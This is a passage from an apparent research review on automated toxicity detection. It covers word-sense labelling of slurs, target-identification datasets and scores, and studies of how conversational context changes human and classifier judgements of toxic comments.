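| Compared with | Before: insults | Before: neutral uses | After: insults | After: neutral uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "grassa" (fat) | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| "cetaceo" (cetacean) | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

Before training, the insult was no closer to "fat" than the animal was. Training on labelled examples changed this, so that each use was closer to the word for its own meaning. The "cracker" plot shows that an untrained model's embeddings can form separate groups, but these figures suggest that the groups don't necessarily match the word's meanings.

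### Asking small language models for the meaning

Muti and colleagues also asked three small open language models from 2023, in Italian, what the listed word meant in each test tweet. Two of them, Llama 2 and an Italian version of the first Llama, mostly gave circular answers like "the word balena means balena".

The third model, Mistral, did much better, particularly with harmless uses. It distinguished the whale from the verb for flashing, but had more trouble with insults. In one tweet, the writer said there was a whole Pacific Ocean between not normalising something and calling a woman a "balena". Mistral defined "balena" as something large and difficult to overcome, like the ocean. It defined "cozza", a mussel or an ugly woman, as an expression of surprise at how beautiful someone was. It seems to have inferred the meaning from the rest of the sentence instead of using the slang sense.

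The prompt included no examples, and the researchers read the answers themselves instead of computing a numerical score. The test shows which mistakes small models made in 2023, but it is weak evidence about current models.

### When the sense is right but the judgement is wrong

In the Italian dataset, 190 of the 581 pejorative uses, or 33%, are in tweets that are not misogynous. Muti and colleagues attribute most of these to reported speech and to insults aimed at men. One tweet asks a woman how she can call herself a "balena" (whale) when she is beautiful. The word is used in its insulting sense, but the writer is rejecting the insult. Another tweet asks what gives someone the right to call people "cagna" (female dog). Mistral identified that word as an insult but treated the writer as using it against the other person.

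Reported speech also caused most of the errors made by the classifier that received notes. A note that the word is pejorative is accurate for these tweets but leaves out whose insult it is. The classifier has to work that out from the rest of the sentence, which it already struggled to do. Liartis and colleagues instructed their language model to treat quotations as non-hateful. They report that this and other changes to the instructions improved results, but don't give a separate figure for quotations.

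Another difficulty is that researchers disagree on how to label the sense of a word when it insults an object. Dinu and colleagues count "What a shitty chair" as a pejorative use that harms nobody. Muti and colleagues told their annotators to label such uses neutral, as in a tweet about an "acida" (sour) answer. By their rule, "Your article is rubbish" contains no pejorative word. This makes the second step easier, but only because the annotators have already considered the word's target as well as its meaning.

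The first step can't help when a toxic comment has no word with an insulting sense, as in "Women belong in the kitchen", another example from Dinu and colleagues. In a phrase like "total rubbish", the program could label "rubbish" as pejorative, but "total" has no insulting dictionary sense. The two-step method could therefore help a post-level classifier recognize a comment containing the phrase as toxic, but it wouldn't help a span tagger mark the whole phrase.

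### Newly coined insults

Sense labels also depend on somebody having recorded the sense, which takes judgement even for well-known words. Franzese and colleagues drew up a shortlist of 23 words for their historical lexicon by asking two Gemini 3 models which words were derogatory in the early twentieth century and which are today. "Troll" was on the shortlist, but they removed it after reading its definitions and samples of its use. Two runs of the same model had only about 20% of their answers in common, so a language model's answers are not a stable source for such a list either.

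Slang changes faster than dictionaries and trained models. In Chinese, "Android" can now mean a person of low status, because social media users contrast owners of Android phones with owners of iPhones. "Big smarty" means a fool. In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 974 such harmless-looking expressions that have acquired a toxic use. They also built SeTox, a program that looks up unfamiliar expressions on the web before judging a sentence.

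SeTox is a version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, trained further on 1,595 examples. It picks out any expression in a sentence that seems to have an unusual meaning, searches for it and uses the results to label the sentence safe or unsafe. One test sentence contained "spring mountain philosophy", a phrase that came from a television show in February 2024 and mocks people who scheme against their group. The original Qwen model, whose training data ended in October 2023, generated a false, harmless meaning for the phrase. SeTox found the real meaning and flagged the sentence as unsafe.

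The table gives the share of 490 toxic sentences that each program detected. "Known" expressions are those that the original Qwen model could explain before the experiment.

| Program | All | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 5.9% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| Best Chinese moderation service tested | 26.3% | 29.1% | 23.3% |
| Original Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1% | 71.3% | 52.4% |
| Trained without search | 87.6% | 90.7% | 85.2% |
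| SeTox | 92.9% | 91.7% | 94.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without search | 91.8% | 92.1% | 91.5% |

Search added nine points for unknown expressions and only one for known ones, which is consistent with the web results supplying missing meanings. But most of SeTox's improvement over the original model came from training. The 484 toxic expressions in the training data and the 490 in the test add up to the total in the collection, so the test expressions apparently weren't in the training data. The program may have learned to flag an odd word in an otherwise ordinary sentence. Without search, it sometimes gave the right label for the wrong reason. For example, it flagged "ice deep underground" as mockery of someone's coldness, when the phrase is a pun on the Chinese for "mentally ill".

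Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger model, came within about a point of SeTox without searching or special training. Cui and colleagues disabled search for all the models they compared with SeTox, so the experiment doesn't show how well a strong model would do with the same help.

The test also favours searching. An expression entered the collection only if its toxic meaning appeared on the first page of Google results, so the information SeTox needed was nearly always available online. The meaning of an insult invented on a forum yesterday would not be. A language model also wrote the example sentences, with instructions that only the new expression should be toxic.

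Judging by its published accuracy, SeTox wrongly flagged only about 2 of the 134 safe sentences. But these sentences appear to contain mostly harmless slang, such as an abbreviation for "forever the best", so they are a weak test of whether the program can avoid flagging a toxic expression when someone uses it innocently. Cui and colleagues do show one sentence that SeTox correctly labelled safe even though it recognized the insulting meaning of "Android". A moderator would need to know how often it does that, because most people who write "Android" are talking about phones.

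## Does identifying the target help?

"Rubbish" is pejorative in "Your argument is rubbish", "You are rubbish" and "Immigrants are rubbish", so the word's sense doesn't distinguish them. A news site might allow the first as criticism, remove the second as a personal attack and treat the third as hate speech. To do the same, a program has to find who or what is under attack as well as the hostile words. Researchers have built several datasets for this since 2019. Programs tested on them often mark the wrong words as the target, and there is little evidence so far that looking for a target helps a program judge whether a comment is toxic.

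### One target type for the whole post

The datasets are easier to compare with an invented sentence, "Your article is rubbish, and so are immigrants," which applies one hostile word to two targets. A program that marks only toxic spans would mark "rubbish" but record neither target.

*Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (2019) introduced OLID, which its makers believed to be the first dataset to label both the type and the target of an offence. The labels apply to whole posts. *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020), the overview of a competition that used the same scheme, gives the questions that annotators answer:

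1. Is the post offensive? Insults, threats and any profanity count.
2. If so, is it aimed at someone or something, or is it only swearing?
3. If it has a target, is that an individual, a group with a shared characteristic such as religion, or something else, such as an organization or an event?

The invented sentence is offensive and has a target, but the third question allows only one answer. "Group" seems the best choice, but that label doesn't record the article, which group the writer attacked, or which words the writer used to attack it.

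*KOLD* (2022), a Korean dataset, kept a version of these levels and added a label for the particular group targeted. Its annotators also highlighted the words that make a comment offensive and the words that identify its target. They looked for the shortest passage that contained every offensive expression, including sarcasm and emojis.

### Pairing each target with its insult

*Target-Based Offensive Language Identification* (Zampieri, Morgan and colleagues, 2023) links offensive phrases to their targets. Its dataset, TBO, records each insult in a tweet as a triple of the target, the offensive phrase (called the "argument") and whether the phrase harms the target. For the paper's example, "Canadians are very friendly, but their politicians are sh\*t," the triple is (politicians, sh\*t, harmful). A toxic-span tagger could find the swear word, but its output wouldn't show whether the writer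 was insulting Canadians or politicians.

The target can be empty, as in a tweet where someone swears and then tells people to stay safe. The phrase can also be harmless, as when someone swears while praising a television series. TBO can therefore distinguish a swear word from an insult, which a plain highlight can't.

Our invented sentence gives two triples, (immigrants, rubbish, harmful) and (your article, rubbish, ?). An annotator could reasonably label the second harmful or not, because the definition depends on harm to the target and an article has no feelings.

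TBO contains 4,673 tweets and 8,020 triples. Zampieri and colleagues chose longer tweets that an automatic labelling method had scored as likely to be offensive and aimed at a group, yet 1,338 of them (29%) had no harmful triple. Offensive words were a poor guide to harm in those tweets, but the percentage is unreliable for tweets in general because of how the sample was selected.

### Checking a post against a rule

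Human moderators work from written rules, while most classifiers learn only from labelled examples. Calabrese, Ross and Lapata (2022), in *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, show why examples may not be enough. A classifier might learn that "Immigrants are parasites" is abusive and "I love artists" isn't, but those examples don't establish whether "Artists are parasites" is abusive. Under a rule against dehumanising people for a protected characteristic, it isn't, because the rule's list includes immigration status but not profession. The sentence about artists is still insulting, so a site that bans all toxic comments would need a different rule.

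Calabrese and colleagues turned each rule into an "intent" with several "slots" to fill with words from the post. The rule on dehumanisation has three slots: a target, a protected characteristic and a dehumanising comparison. A post breaks the rule only if all three have something in them. Another slot records whether the writer rejects the hostile statement, as in "It's nonsense to say that Polish people are nasty". In symbols:

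violation = target ∧ characteristic ∧ comparison ∧ ¬rejection

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". In the invented sentence, "immigrants" fills both the target and the characteristic slots, and "rubbish" fills the comparison slot, so the sentence breaks the rule. "Your article is rubbish" on its own would not break it, since an article has no protected characteristic. Annotators recorded only one opinion per post and gave priority to the hateful one, so here they would leave out the opinion about the article.

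The resulting dataset, PLEAD, has 3,535 posts. People originally wrote them to fool a hate speech classifier, so they are harder to classify than ordinary posts. Harmless posts are also more useful for training than they would be with a single label. "Artists are parasites" breaks no hate speech rule, but it still helps train the program to find a target and a comparison.

### Adding the group under attack

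In *STATE ToxiCN*, Bai, Yin and colleagues (2025) annotated 8,029 posts from the Chinese websites Zhihu and Tieba with four linked fields: the target, what the post says about it, whether this is hateful and which kind of group it attacks. In "No one will ever like you, you idiot", the target is "you" and the phrase about it is "idiot". The annotators labelled this non-hateful because it insults an individual, though it would be toxic under the usual definition. The invented sentence would get one non-hateful entry for the article and one hateful entry for immigrants.

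The phrase needn't contain an insult. In "Gay people are a high-risk group for HIV", the annotators marked everything after "are" and labelled the statement hateful towards gay people and people living with AIDS. The word that names the target can itself be toxic. One writer posted that they really hate "默", a character that normally means "silence". It combines the characters for "black" and "dog", and some forum users write it as a slur for Black people. A program that treats the word as "silence" will miss both the target and the hate.

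### Describing what the comment implies

These schemes work best when a post contains words that an annotator can mark. *A Position Paper on Toxic Reasoning* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) presents a "toxic reasoning schema" for describing what a comment implies. The schema separates a proposition about some subject from people's attitudes towards that proposition.

The proposition places the subject in a situation, gives it a quality or describes its behaviour. It can be positive or negative, refer to the past, present or future, and compare the subject with someone else. The attitudes include whether the author believes the proposition, wants it to be true or intends to make it true. Annotators also estimate whether the general public and experts would believe it.

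A threat, for example, is an intention to put someone in a negative situation in the future. In "That chick needs a high-five in the face with a chair", the proposition is that someone will be harmed, and the annotator then judges how much the author wants this to happen.

The schema can also describe toxic praise. "Japanese people have higher IQ" attributes a positive quality to a group, so it contains no insult to pair with a target. Schouten and colleagues class such a statement as toxic if experts would disbelieve it. This example demeans everyone outside the group it names.

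For the invented sentence, the main proposition would be that immigrants have a negative quality, which the author apparently believes. An annotator could write a second proposition about the article, but annotators for ToxiREX, the dataset built on the schema, described only what they saw as each comment's main implication. The dataset contains Reddit comments in six languages, and annotators read each one in its thread. OpenAI's GPT-4o annotated about 125,000 comments for training, and people annotated just under 3,000 for testing.

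### How well programs find targets

The best program that Zampieri and colleagues tested on TBO combined BERT with a method that predicts all three parts of a triple (the target, the offensive phrase and the harm label). Its F1 was 0.44 on target words, 0.26 on words in the offensive phrase and 0.23 on complete triples, which counted only if all three parts were exactly right.

Most of the difficulty was in finding the words. The F1 for target and phrase together was 0.24, and also requiring the correct harm label lowered it by only one point. But the pairs the program found exactly were probably among the easiest to judge.

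For the Chinese data, Bai and colleagues reported an exact score and a more lenient one. Lu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of CCL25-Eval Task 10*, describe a competition on the same dataset whose lenient score accepts a target or phrase if it is more than 50% similar to the answer key:

similarity = 2M / (length of prediction + length of answer)

M is the number of characters that the answer and the marked text share in the same order. If the answer is "your article" and the program marks "article", the similarity is 2 × 7 / (7 + 12) = 0.74, which is close enough. The program would get no credit under the exact score.

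The table compares models on the Chinese test set. The Llama model was fine-tuned on the training posts, while the others worked from instructions and examples. "Complete" means the target, the phrase and the hate label were all correct.

| Program | Target, exact | Phrase, exact | Complete, exact | Complete, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 64.1 | 36.7 | 27.0 | 51.6 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 48.2 | 22.8 | 15.0 | 37.2 |
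| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 18.9 | 10.6 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 in SPAR-Hate | 52.6 | 23.1 | 13.3 | 34.4 |

The GPT-5.4 results come from *SPAR-Hate* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Its system splits a text into parts with one target each, then asks a language model for possible triples from the viewpoints of a victim, a moderator and a bystander who knows the local culture. It keeps the best-supported answers. This improved GPT-5.4's results on complete triples but slightly lowered its score for targets.

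The small fine-tuned model scored about twice as high on exact triples as GPT-5.4 did with SPAR-Hate, likely in part because it was trained on thousands of examples of which words these annotators highlight and where each highlight begins and ends. Those boundaries are especially uncertain in Chinese, which has no spaces between words. But the fine-tuned model also led by 17 points on the lenient score, so boundaries can't explain the whole difference.

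Including the group label makes the task a little harder still. The 2025 competition drew valid results from 100 teams, and the best exact score for all four fields in the final round was 25.6. In *Penetrating Linguistic Disguises*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) raised the score on the dataset to 30.1 with a program that looks up the hateful meanings of slang and labels pairs of words instead of writing out answers. The program scored 5.8 points higher than the best fine-tuned language model they compared it with, but most of its answers still differed from the annotators' in at least one field.

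In English Wikipedia comments, the gap between how well models detect vulgar words and how well they detect targets is especially wide. The best model that Pachinger and colleagues tested, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, had a micro F1 of 0.77 on vulgar words and 0.27 on target words. GPT-4, with five examples in the prompt, reached only 0.18 on targets, though the researchers did not try to improve the prompt. On AustroTox, the Austrian dataset, the best scores were similar, at 0.71 for vulgar words and 0.24 for targets.

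Part of the gap comes from the scoring. For vulgar words, the program only had to decide whether each word was vulgar. For targets, it also had to label each one as an individual, a group or something else, and the wrong label counted as an error. It also had to work out whether the comment was toxic, because only toxic comments have marked targets. The 50-point difference therefore overstates how much harder it is just to locate a target than to find a vulgar word.

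GPT-4o had trouble locating targets in ToxiREX too. Schouten and colleagues measured the overlap between its highlights and annotators' by dividing the number of words both marked by the number either marked. If an annotator marks "you" and a program marks "you", "your" and "article", the overlap is 1/3. For the subjects of toxic implications, GPT-4o's average overlap was between 0.19 and 0.23, depending on the language.

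GPT-4o was better at identifying the kind of subject a comment had, such as another participant in the conversation or a group. When both it and the annotator found an implication, its F1 was 0.76, compared with 0.50 for guessing each answer in proportion to its frequency. Schouten and colleagues reviewed the disagreements on 47 English comments. GPT-4o's description was the same as at least one annotator's for 10 of these comments and nearly the same for another 13. It found no implication in 14, and its description matched no annotator's in the other 10.

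### Why targets are hard to mark

Pronouns cause some of the errors. Pachinger and colleagues' annotators marked a pronoun as the target if the comment didn't mention the target in any other way. The target is therefore "He" in "He is a clown", but presumably "Smith" in "Smith wrote this. He is a clown". A program has to search the whole comment for a name before it can decide whether to mark the pronoun. ToxiREX's annotators followed a different rule and could mark both "that chick" and a later "her" as the subject of one comment.

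Repeated mentions of the target divided the annotators, and they can also make a program's correct answer look wrong. A program that marks the second "Smith" in a comment gets no credit if the answer key has the first. Even among 30 posts whose target all five annotators had marked, Pachinger and colleagues found 10 that mentioned the target more than once. A score that accepted any mention of the right target would be more useful to a moderator, who mainly needs to know who is under attack.

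Human annotators also often give different answers from each other. In PLEAD, different annotators' target highlights overlapped by 57–71% of their length on average, but an expert who reviewed half of the posts approved at least 95% of them. Two annotators filled in every slot identically for a non-hateful post only 22% of the time. Calabrese and colleagues' program achieved an exact match on 14% of such posts, so exact matching understates its performance.

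When a post mentions several people or groups, programs can attach the insult to the wrong one. Calabrese and colleagues found this mistake repeatedly in the 50 posts they reviewed, especially when the post only implied the right target. One racist post compared people with brown skin to animals and then claimed that they obey Jews. The program recorded Jews as the target of the comparison. An error like this might not change the decision to remove the post, but it could give the moderator a false reason for it.

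Their program also generated targets that weren't in the post. In one post about keeping foxes out because they steal food from pets, the program replaced "foxes" with "apes". Calabrese and colleagues attribute such errors to stereotypes that are common in the training data. They suggest allowing the program to output only words that appear in the post, which would prevent it from inventing a target but not from choosing the wrong one.

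Sometimes the target is named only elsewhere in the conversation. One ToxiREX thread is about Ukrainians who joined a Pride parade in Warsaw. A user asks why a foreigner should have a right to say how another country is run, and later complains of "cultural imperialism". Neither comment mentions Ukrainians, so a program that receives only the comment can't find the target in its text. The annotators recorded Ukrainians as the subject of both comments because they had read the earlier messages.

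Bai and colleagues removed posts without a clear target when they built the Chinese dataset. This makes the remaining posts easier to annotate and probably raises the scores. It may also help explain why their annotators agreed more on target spans (kappa 0.65) than the ToxiREX annotators did on the type of subject (average kappa 0.36). The ToxiREX kappa ranges from 0.03 for Turkish to 0.81 for Dutch, but those two values are based on only 19 and 29 comments.

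### Whether the target improves the decision

Some decisions depend on who the target is. For example, a program can't apply a rule that protects immigrants but not artists unless it can tell the two apart. But it may be able to do so without marking the exact words that refer to the target. Pachinger and colleagues' RoBERTa model reached an F1 of 0.90 at classifying whole comments as toxic, although the same type of model scored only 0.27 at marking target words.

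Calabrese and colleagues' results allow the most direct comparison. Their slot-filling program scored an F1 of 74.8 at deciding whether a post was hateful. Five copies of an ordinary RoBERTa classifier, which differed only in their random starting values, averaged 80.0 on the same dataset. The slot-filling program also scored slightly lower, 45.8 against an average of 49.2, on a test that alters posts to mislead classifiers that rely on particular words. Calabrese and colleagues object that this test is sometimes unfair, because adding a hostile word can make a harmless post hateful while its label stays the same.

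They argue that the ordinary classifier's higher F1 is misleading. Two of the five copies had the same F1, 80.7, but one correctly passed 63% of HateCheck's positive sentences about groups and the other only 23%. The two copies had evidently learned different things from the same posts, but F1 didn't show the difference. Mistakes are easier to find in a program that fills slots, because a developer can see whether it chose the wrong target or misread the hostile phrase. That is a good reason to prefer such a program for some purposes, but it doesn't show that the program makes better decisions.

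The results on TBO suggest the same thing, though less clearly. A BERT classifier that judged whole tweets had an F1 of 0.75 for harmfulness, compared with 0.69 for the best program that predicted triples. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because one is calculated over tweets and the other over triples, and a tweet is harmful if any of its triples is.

Lyu and colleagues' experiments suggest that a program can get better at finding targets and worse at judging harm. They ran SPAR-Hate on 800 TBO tweets with Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, and then removed parts of the system:

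| Version | Target F1 | Harm F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 43.5 | 59.3 |
| Without splitting the text by target | 47.0 | 57.2 |
| Without the victim's viewpoint | 44.7 | 57.2 |
| Without the moderator's viewpoint | 44.3 | 59.1 |

Every removal in the table raised the target score and lowered the harm score. The changes are small, and some could be due to chance. The system also classifies harm only for the targets it has found, so the harm scores of different versions don't cover exactly the same cases. Still, if finding the target were the main obstacle to judging harm, the two scores should have tended to rise together.

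All these programs had to find the targets themselves, and their errors may have cancelled out the benefit of knowing the target. Muti and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of Italian insults by also giving their classifier word senses labelled by people, which raised its score considerably. None of the comparisons here includes a similar test with targets labelled by people.

On present evidence, marking the target is more useful for explaining a toxicity decision than for making it. The target often adds little to a general toxicity label. For example, "You're an idiot" is toxic whoever "you" is. The target matters more for harsh remarks about articles, edits and ideas, but these datasets contain few direct tests of them.

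Pachinger and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Calabrese and others in which experienced moderators worked faster when given structured explanations of what was harmful in a post and which rule it broke. Such an explanation saves time only if the moderator can trust it. A moderator who reads that a post compares Jews to animals, when the comparison was about another group, has to go back to the post and work out the target anyway.

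## How much does the surrounding conversation change the judgement?

Suppose that someone replies "Typical troll behaviour" to each of these comments:

- "The creature hides under the bridge and demands payment from the goats."
- "I posted the same fake quote in ten threads to watch people get angry."
- "I lost my job last week. Does anyone know how to apply for benefits?"

Under the comment about goats, the reply is a harmless remark about a folk tale. Under the admission about fake quotes, it is a blunt but fair description. Under the request for help, it accuses someone in trouble of acting in bad faith, and most people would call it rude. A program that receives only the reply has to give it the same score all three times.

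In random samples, about one label in twenty changes when annotators can read the previous comment. Studies of threads chosen for their hostility report much larger figures, partly because they count different things. Giving classifiers the extra text has usually helped them very little.

### Labelling the same posts twice

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave 250 random comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two separate groups of crowd workers. One group read only the comment, while the other also read the discussion's title and the comment being answered (the parent). Three people in each group judged every comment. The two groups' overall labels differed for 13 comments (5.2%). Nine of these were labelled toxic only by the group that saw the parent, and four only by the group that didn't.

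With so few changes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. A split at least as uneven as nine to four would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, but a larger sample shows a difference in the same direction. Workers who saw the parent comment called 151 of 10,000 comments toxic, compared with 59 of a different 10,000 for workers who didn't see it.

Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, ran a bigger test on 10,000 comments from Civil Comments, the news collection behind ToxicSpans. About ten raters had originally judged each comment without its parent. Five new raters per comment now judged it with the parent. The researchers measured the change as:

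δ = s(without parent) − s(with parent)

When raters saw the parent comment, the share who found the reply toxic stayed the same for 66.1% of the comments, fell for 24.3%, and rose for 9.6%. Most shifts were too small to matter, and 94.7% of the comments kept the same toxic or non-toxic label. One large shift involved the reply "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale". About 37% of raters found it toxic on its own, but 80% did when they saw that it answered "Oh Don you are soooo predictable."

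In both experiments, therefore, about 5% of the labels changed. This small share matters because toxic comments are also rare. In the Wikipedia sample, the workers who saw the parent found 16 toxic comments, nine of which the other group had missed. In the news comments, Yue and Vance found that the original raters had called 7.2% of the replies toxic, while the raters who saw the parent called only 1.2% toxic, so at least five out of six of the original toxic labels had changed.

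Some of that drop may not be due to the parent comment. The new raters were a separate group selected for high accuracy, and they didn't rate the comments without the parent. Two groups who both saw no context would also have disagreed about some comments, and neither experiment measured how many.

### Larger effects on Twitter and Reddit

For *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini and colleagues drew on the same pool of crowd workers for both rounds of labelling, three months apart, and showed them all the earlier tweets they could retrieve. Their counts break down the overall fall in abusive labels, from 18% to 10%, by length of thread:

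| Earlier tweets available | Abusive without them | Abusive with them | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 11.6% | 42% |
| 2–5 | 18.1% | 9.7% | 47% |
| 6 or more | 14.1% | 6.2% | 56% |

Tweets in longer threads seemed less abusive even before annotators read the conversation, and reading it also reduced how abusive they seemed by a larger proportion. Swearing accounts for much of the change. The correlation between containing a swear word and being labelled abusive dropped from 0.77 to 0.39 once annotators could read the conversation.

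Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, checked the 1,070 tweets whose label had changed, 81% of them from toxic to harmless. One of these tweets called snakes "slithery sinister bastards" in reply to news of a man found inside a python. A member of the research team judged that 55% of the changed tweets needed the context, 31% had been mislabelled in one of the two annotation rounds, and 14% were unclear. If that judgement is right, about 7% of the 8,018 tweets depended on context, rather than the 13% whose labels changed.

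*Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2022) reports the largest effect, with 38.3% of labels changing when crowd workers saw the parent comment as well as the reply. The study used a list of hate words to find 6,846 pairs of Reddit comments in which the parent or the reply contained one. One group of workers saw only the reply, and a separate group also saw the parent. Both groups labelled the reply as hate, neutral or counter-hate (a reply that challenges someone else's hate). "A brick is more effective" was neutral on its own, but hateful under a comment proposing to hit a woman with a chair. "You're a sick person" changed from hate to counter-hate because it answered an obscene insult.

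The most common change was from neutral to counter-hate, at about a third of the total. The paper's text describes the main changes in the opposite direction, but its table labels and the overall totals fit this reading. If we count only changes between hateful and not hateful, the figure falls to about 21%, and slightly more replies became hateful than stopped being hateful.

*Introducing CAD* (Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) presents the Contextual Abuse Dataset, for which trained annotators read whole Reddit threads in order and recorded whether they needed earlier messages to recognize each piece of abuse. They needed them for 25–32% of the abuse, depending on whether it attacked an identity, an affiliation or a person. Sometimes a pronoun such as "they" referred to a group named earlier. In other cases the writer endorsed someone else's abuse, as when one person writes about wanting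 to shoot members of a group and another answers "Go do it!"

### Why the estimates differ

| Posts | How researchers chose them | Context shown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 Wikipedia comments | at random | parent and title | 5.2% changed label |
| 10,000 news comments | at random | parent | 5.3% changed label |
| 8,018 tweets | without keywords | all earlier tweets available | 13% changed label |
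| 6,846 Reddit replies | with hate words | parent | 38% changed label, or 21% for hateful or not |
| 26,550 Reddit entries | from 16 forums likely to contain abuse | earlier thread | 25–32% of abuse needed context |

The Reddit forums look much less unusual when each figure is a share of all entries. Only about a fifth of the Reddit entries were abusive, so abuse that needed context made up roughly 5–6% of the total, close to the figures for Wikipedia and the news comments. The Reddit figure leaves out hostile-looking entries that the thread made harmless.

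Much of the remaining gap comes from how researchers choose the posts. A random comment usually reads as polite whether or not the parent comment is shown. A comment found by searching for a hate word, or written in reply to one, is much more likely to be a slur, a quotation, a joke or an objection, and the parent often helps readers tell these apart.

The number of changed judgements also depends on which labels a study uses and what it counts as a change. Raters can't reliably recognize counter-hate without knowing what it counters, so a study that includes that label will find more changes than one that asks only about toxicity. In the study by Xenos and colleagues, some raters' judgements shifted for 34% of the comments, but only 5.3% of the comments changed label. In a further random sample of 250 comments, the shift was larger than the combined standard errors of the two groups' scores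 for 17.2%.

A longer excerpt gives annotators more chances to change their minds, as the tweets suggest, but only if they read it. In early trials for the 2020 study, crowd workers who saw more of the discussion tended to ignore it entirely. The researchers went back to showing one parent comment, and made people read it by asking whether it was more or less toxic than the reply.

The studies also disagree about whether context makes comments look more or less toxic. Seeing the parent post made Wikipedia comments look more toxic on balance, but made news comments and tweets look less toxic. Xenos and colleagues describe their result as consistent with the Wikipedia study, though the published counts show opposite effects. One likely reason for the difference is that only 11 of the 250 Wikipedia comments looked toxic on their own, so few could be relabelled as non-toxic. Tweets also contain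 far more swearing that turns out to be friendly.

### Ways to give a classifier the conversation

The simplest method joins the parent and the reply into one text. Researchers who use BERT usually put a special marker between the two to show where the reply begins. Another method turns the conversation and the reply into separate lists of numbers and combines them in a final step. Anuchitanukul and colleagues tried three versions of this. One encoded all the earlier messages as a single text, one added together the lists for each message, and one processed the messages in order with a recurrent network. *Context Matters* (2025) instead derives features from the parent and the reply to help identify whom the reply attacks.

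A prompt to a general-purpose language model can label a statement and its context separately. *ModelCitizens* (2025) uses a prompt with separate fields for the context, the statement and a reply to it, and has the model judge whether the statement is harmful in that context. Perspective has no such fields, so the researchers joined the texts and used Perspective to score them as one.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested several of these methods on the Wikipedia comments. Adding the parent comment did not improve BERT models trained on those comments. With the parent included, Perspective's AUC rose from 79.3 to 81.9 and the AUC of a BERT model trained on news comments rose from 78.1 to 81.7, but neither gain was statistically significant. Each test set had about 30 toxic comments, so the experiment could have detected only a large improvement.

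The later comparison by Anuchitanukul and colleagues covers more data. The table gives F1 for the toxic class:

| Test posts | Reply alone | Texts joined | Best separate encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, with some labels corrected | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.413 |
| Reddit threads found with hate words | 0.803 | 0.669 | 0.811 |
| Contextual Abuse Dataset, all posts | 0.511 | 0.478 | 0.525 |
| The same dataset, abuse that needed context | 0.562 | 0.550 | 0.681 |

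In every row, joining the texts scored lower than leaving out the conversation. The researchers attribute this to the model's length limit, which cut off long threads. Encoding the texts separately made little difference except on abuse that annotators said they couldn't recognize without the thread. Every post in that last row is toxic, so the scores imply that separate encoding raised the share of abuse the model found from 39% to 52%. A model could achieve the same by flagging more posts of every kind, but this one also scored slightly higher on the full dataset, which suggests that it didn't simply do that. Only the recurrent network made this gain, while the other two designs scored 0.576 and 0.550.

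*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) lists three other studies that report clearer benefits from context. In one, adding usernames and article titles raised F1 by 5 points. In another, adding earlier Facebook comments raised F1 by 6 points for identifying the target. In the third, adding article titles and earlier comments raised F1 by 2 points for deciding whether a post was hateful and by 6 for deciding which kind of hate it was. The larger gains for identifying the target and kind of hate make sense, because a thread often names a target that the reply leaves out, while the reply's tone alone may be enough to show hostility.

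### Why the added text often fails to help

Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies can be judged correctly only with the parent comment, in line with the random samples. If a classifier uses the parent to get 10 more of those 50 right, its accuracy rises by one percentage point. If the extra text also causes 10 new errors among the other 950, the gain disappears. Xenos and colleagues found a similar effect with Perspective. Adding the parent reduced its average error only among comments whose toxicity score had shifted by at least 0.2, and those comments were too rare to affect the overall result.

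Labels given without context can also penalize a classifier for using context correctly. Xenos and colleagues imagine someone asking for the title of "that 'hell out' movie" and getting the answer "Keep the hell out". Raters who see only the answer will probably call it toxic. A classifier scored against their label is then marked wrong if it uses the question to judge the answer harmless, and training on many such labels teaches it to ignore the parent comment. Berezin and colleagues argue that context is part of what toxicity is, so adding it to a classifier's input can't correct labels that people gave without it.

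Better labels don't necessarily solve the problem, though. Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, trained four language models on 7,388 English and Danish comment pairs that people had labelled as pairs. Adding the parent comment raised the best average F1 only from 81.6% to 82.0%. Another model lost two points, and a third model's F1 on hate speech fell from 55% to 37%.

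The models in the study also predicted whether the reply agrees with its parent, which a reader often can't tell without seeing the parent. Including the parent still changed F1 by no more than about two points in either direction. This suggests the models made poor use of the parent, since it must have contained relevant information. Several thousand pairs may be too few for models of this type to learn how a reply relates to the comment above it.

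Hostile words in the parent can also leak into the reply's score. In the separate encodings that Anuchitanukul and colleagues used, the final step amounts to:

score = σ(a·c + b·r + k)

Here c and r are the lists of numbers for the conversation and the reply, a and b are learned weights, k is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. A given conversation adds the same amount, a·c, to the total whatever the reply is. A hostile thread therefore raises the total for a polite reply as much as for an insult.

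The formula also has to rank any two replies in the same order, whatever message they answer. But "Go do it!" is worse than "You're a sick person" as a reply to someone who wants to shoot people, and much better as a reply to someone who wants to learn to swim. Joining the texts removes that restriction, because BERT can compare the words of one message with those of the other, but it then has to distinguish which writer wrote which words.

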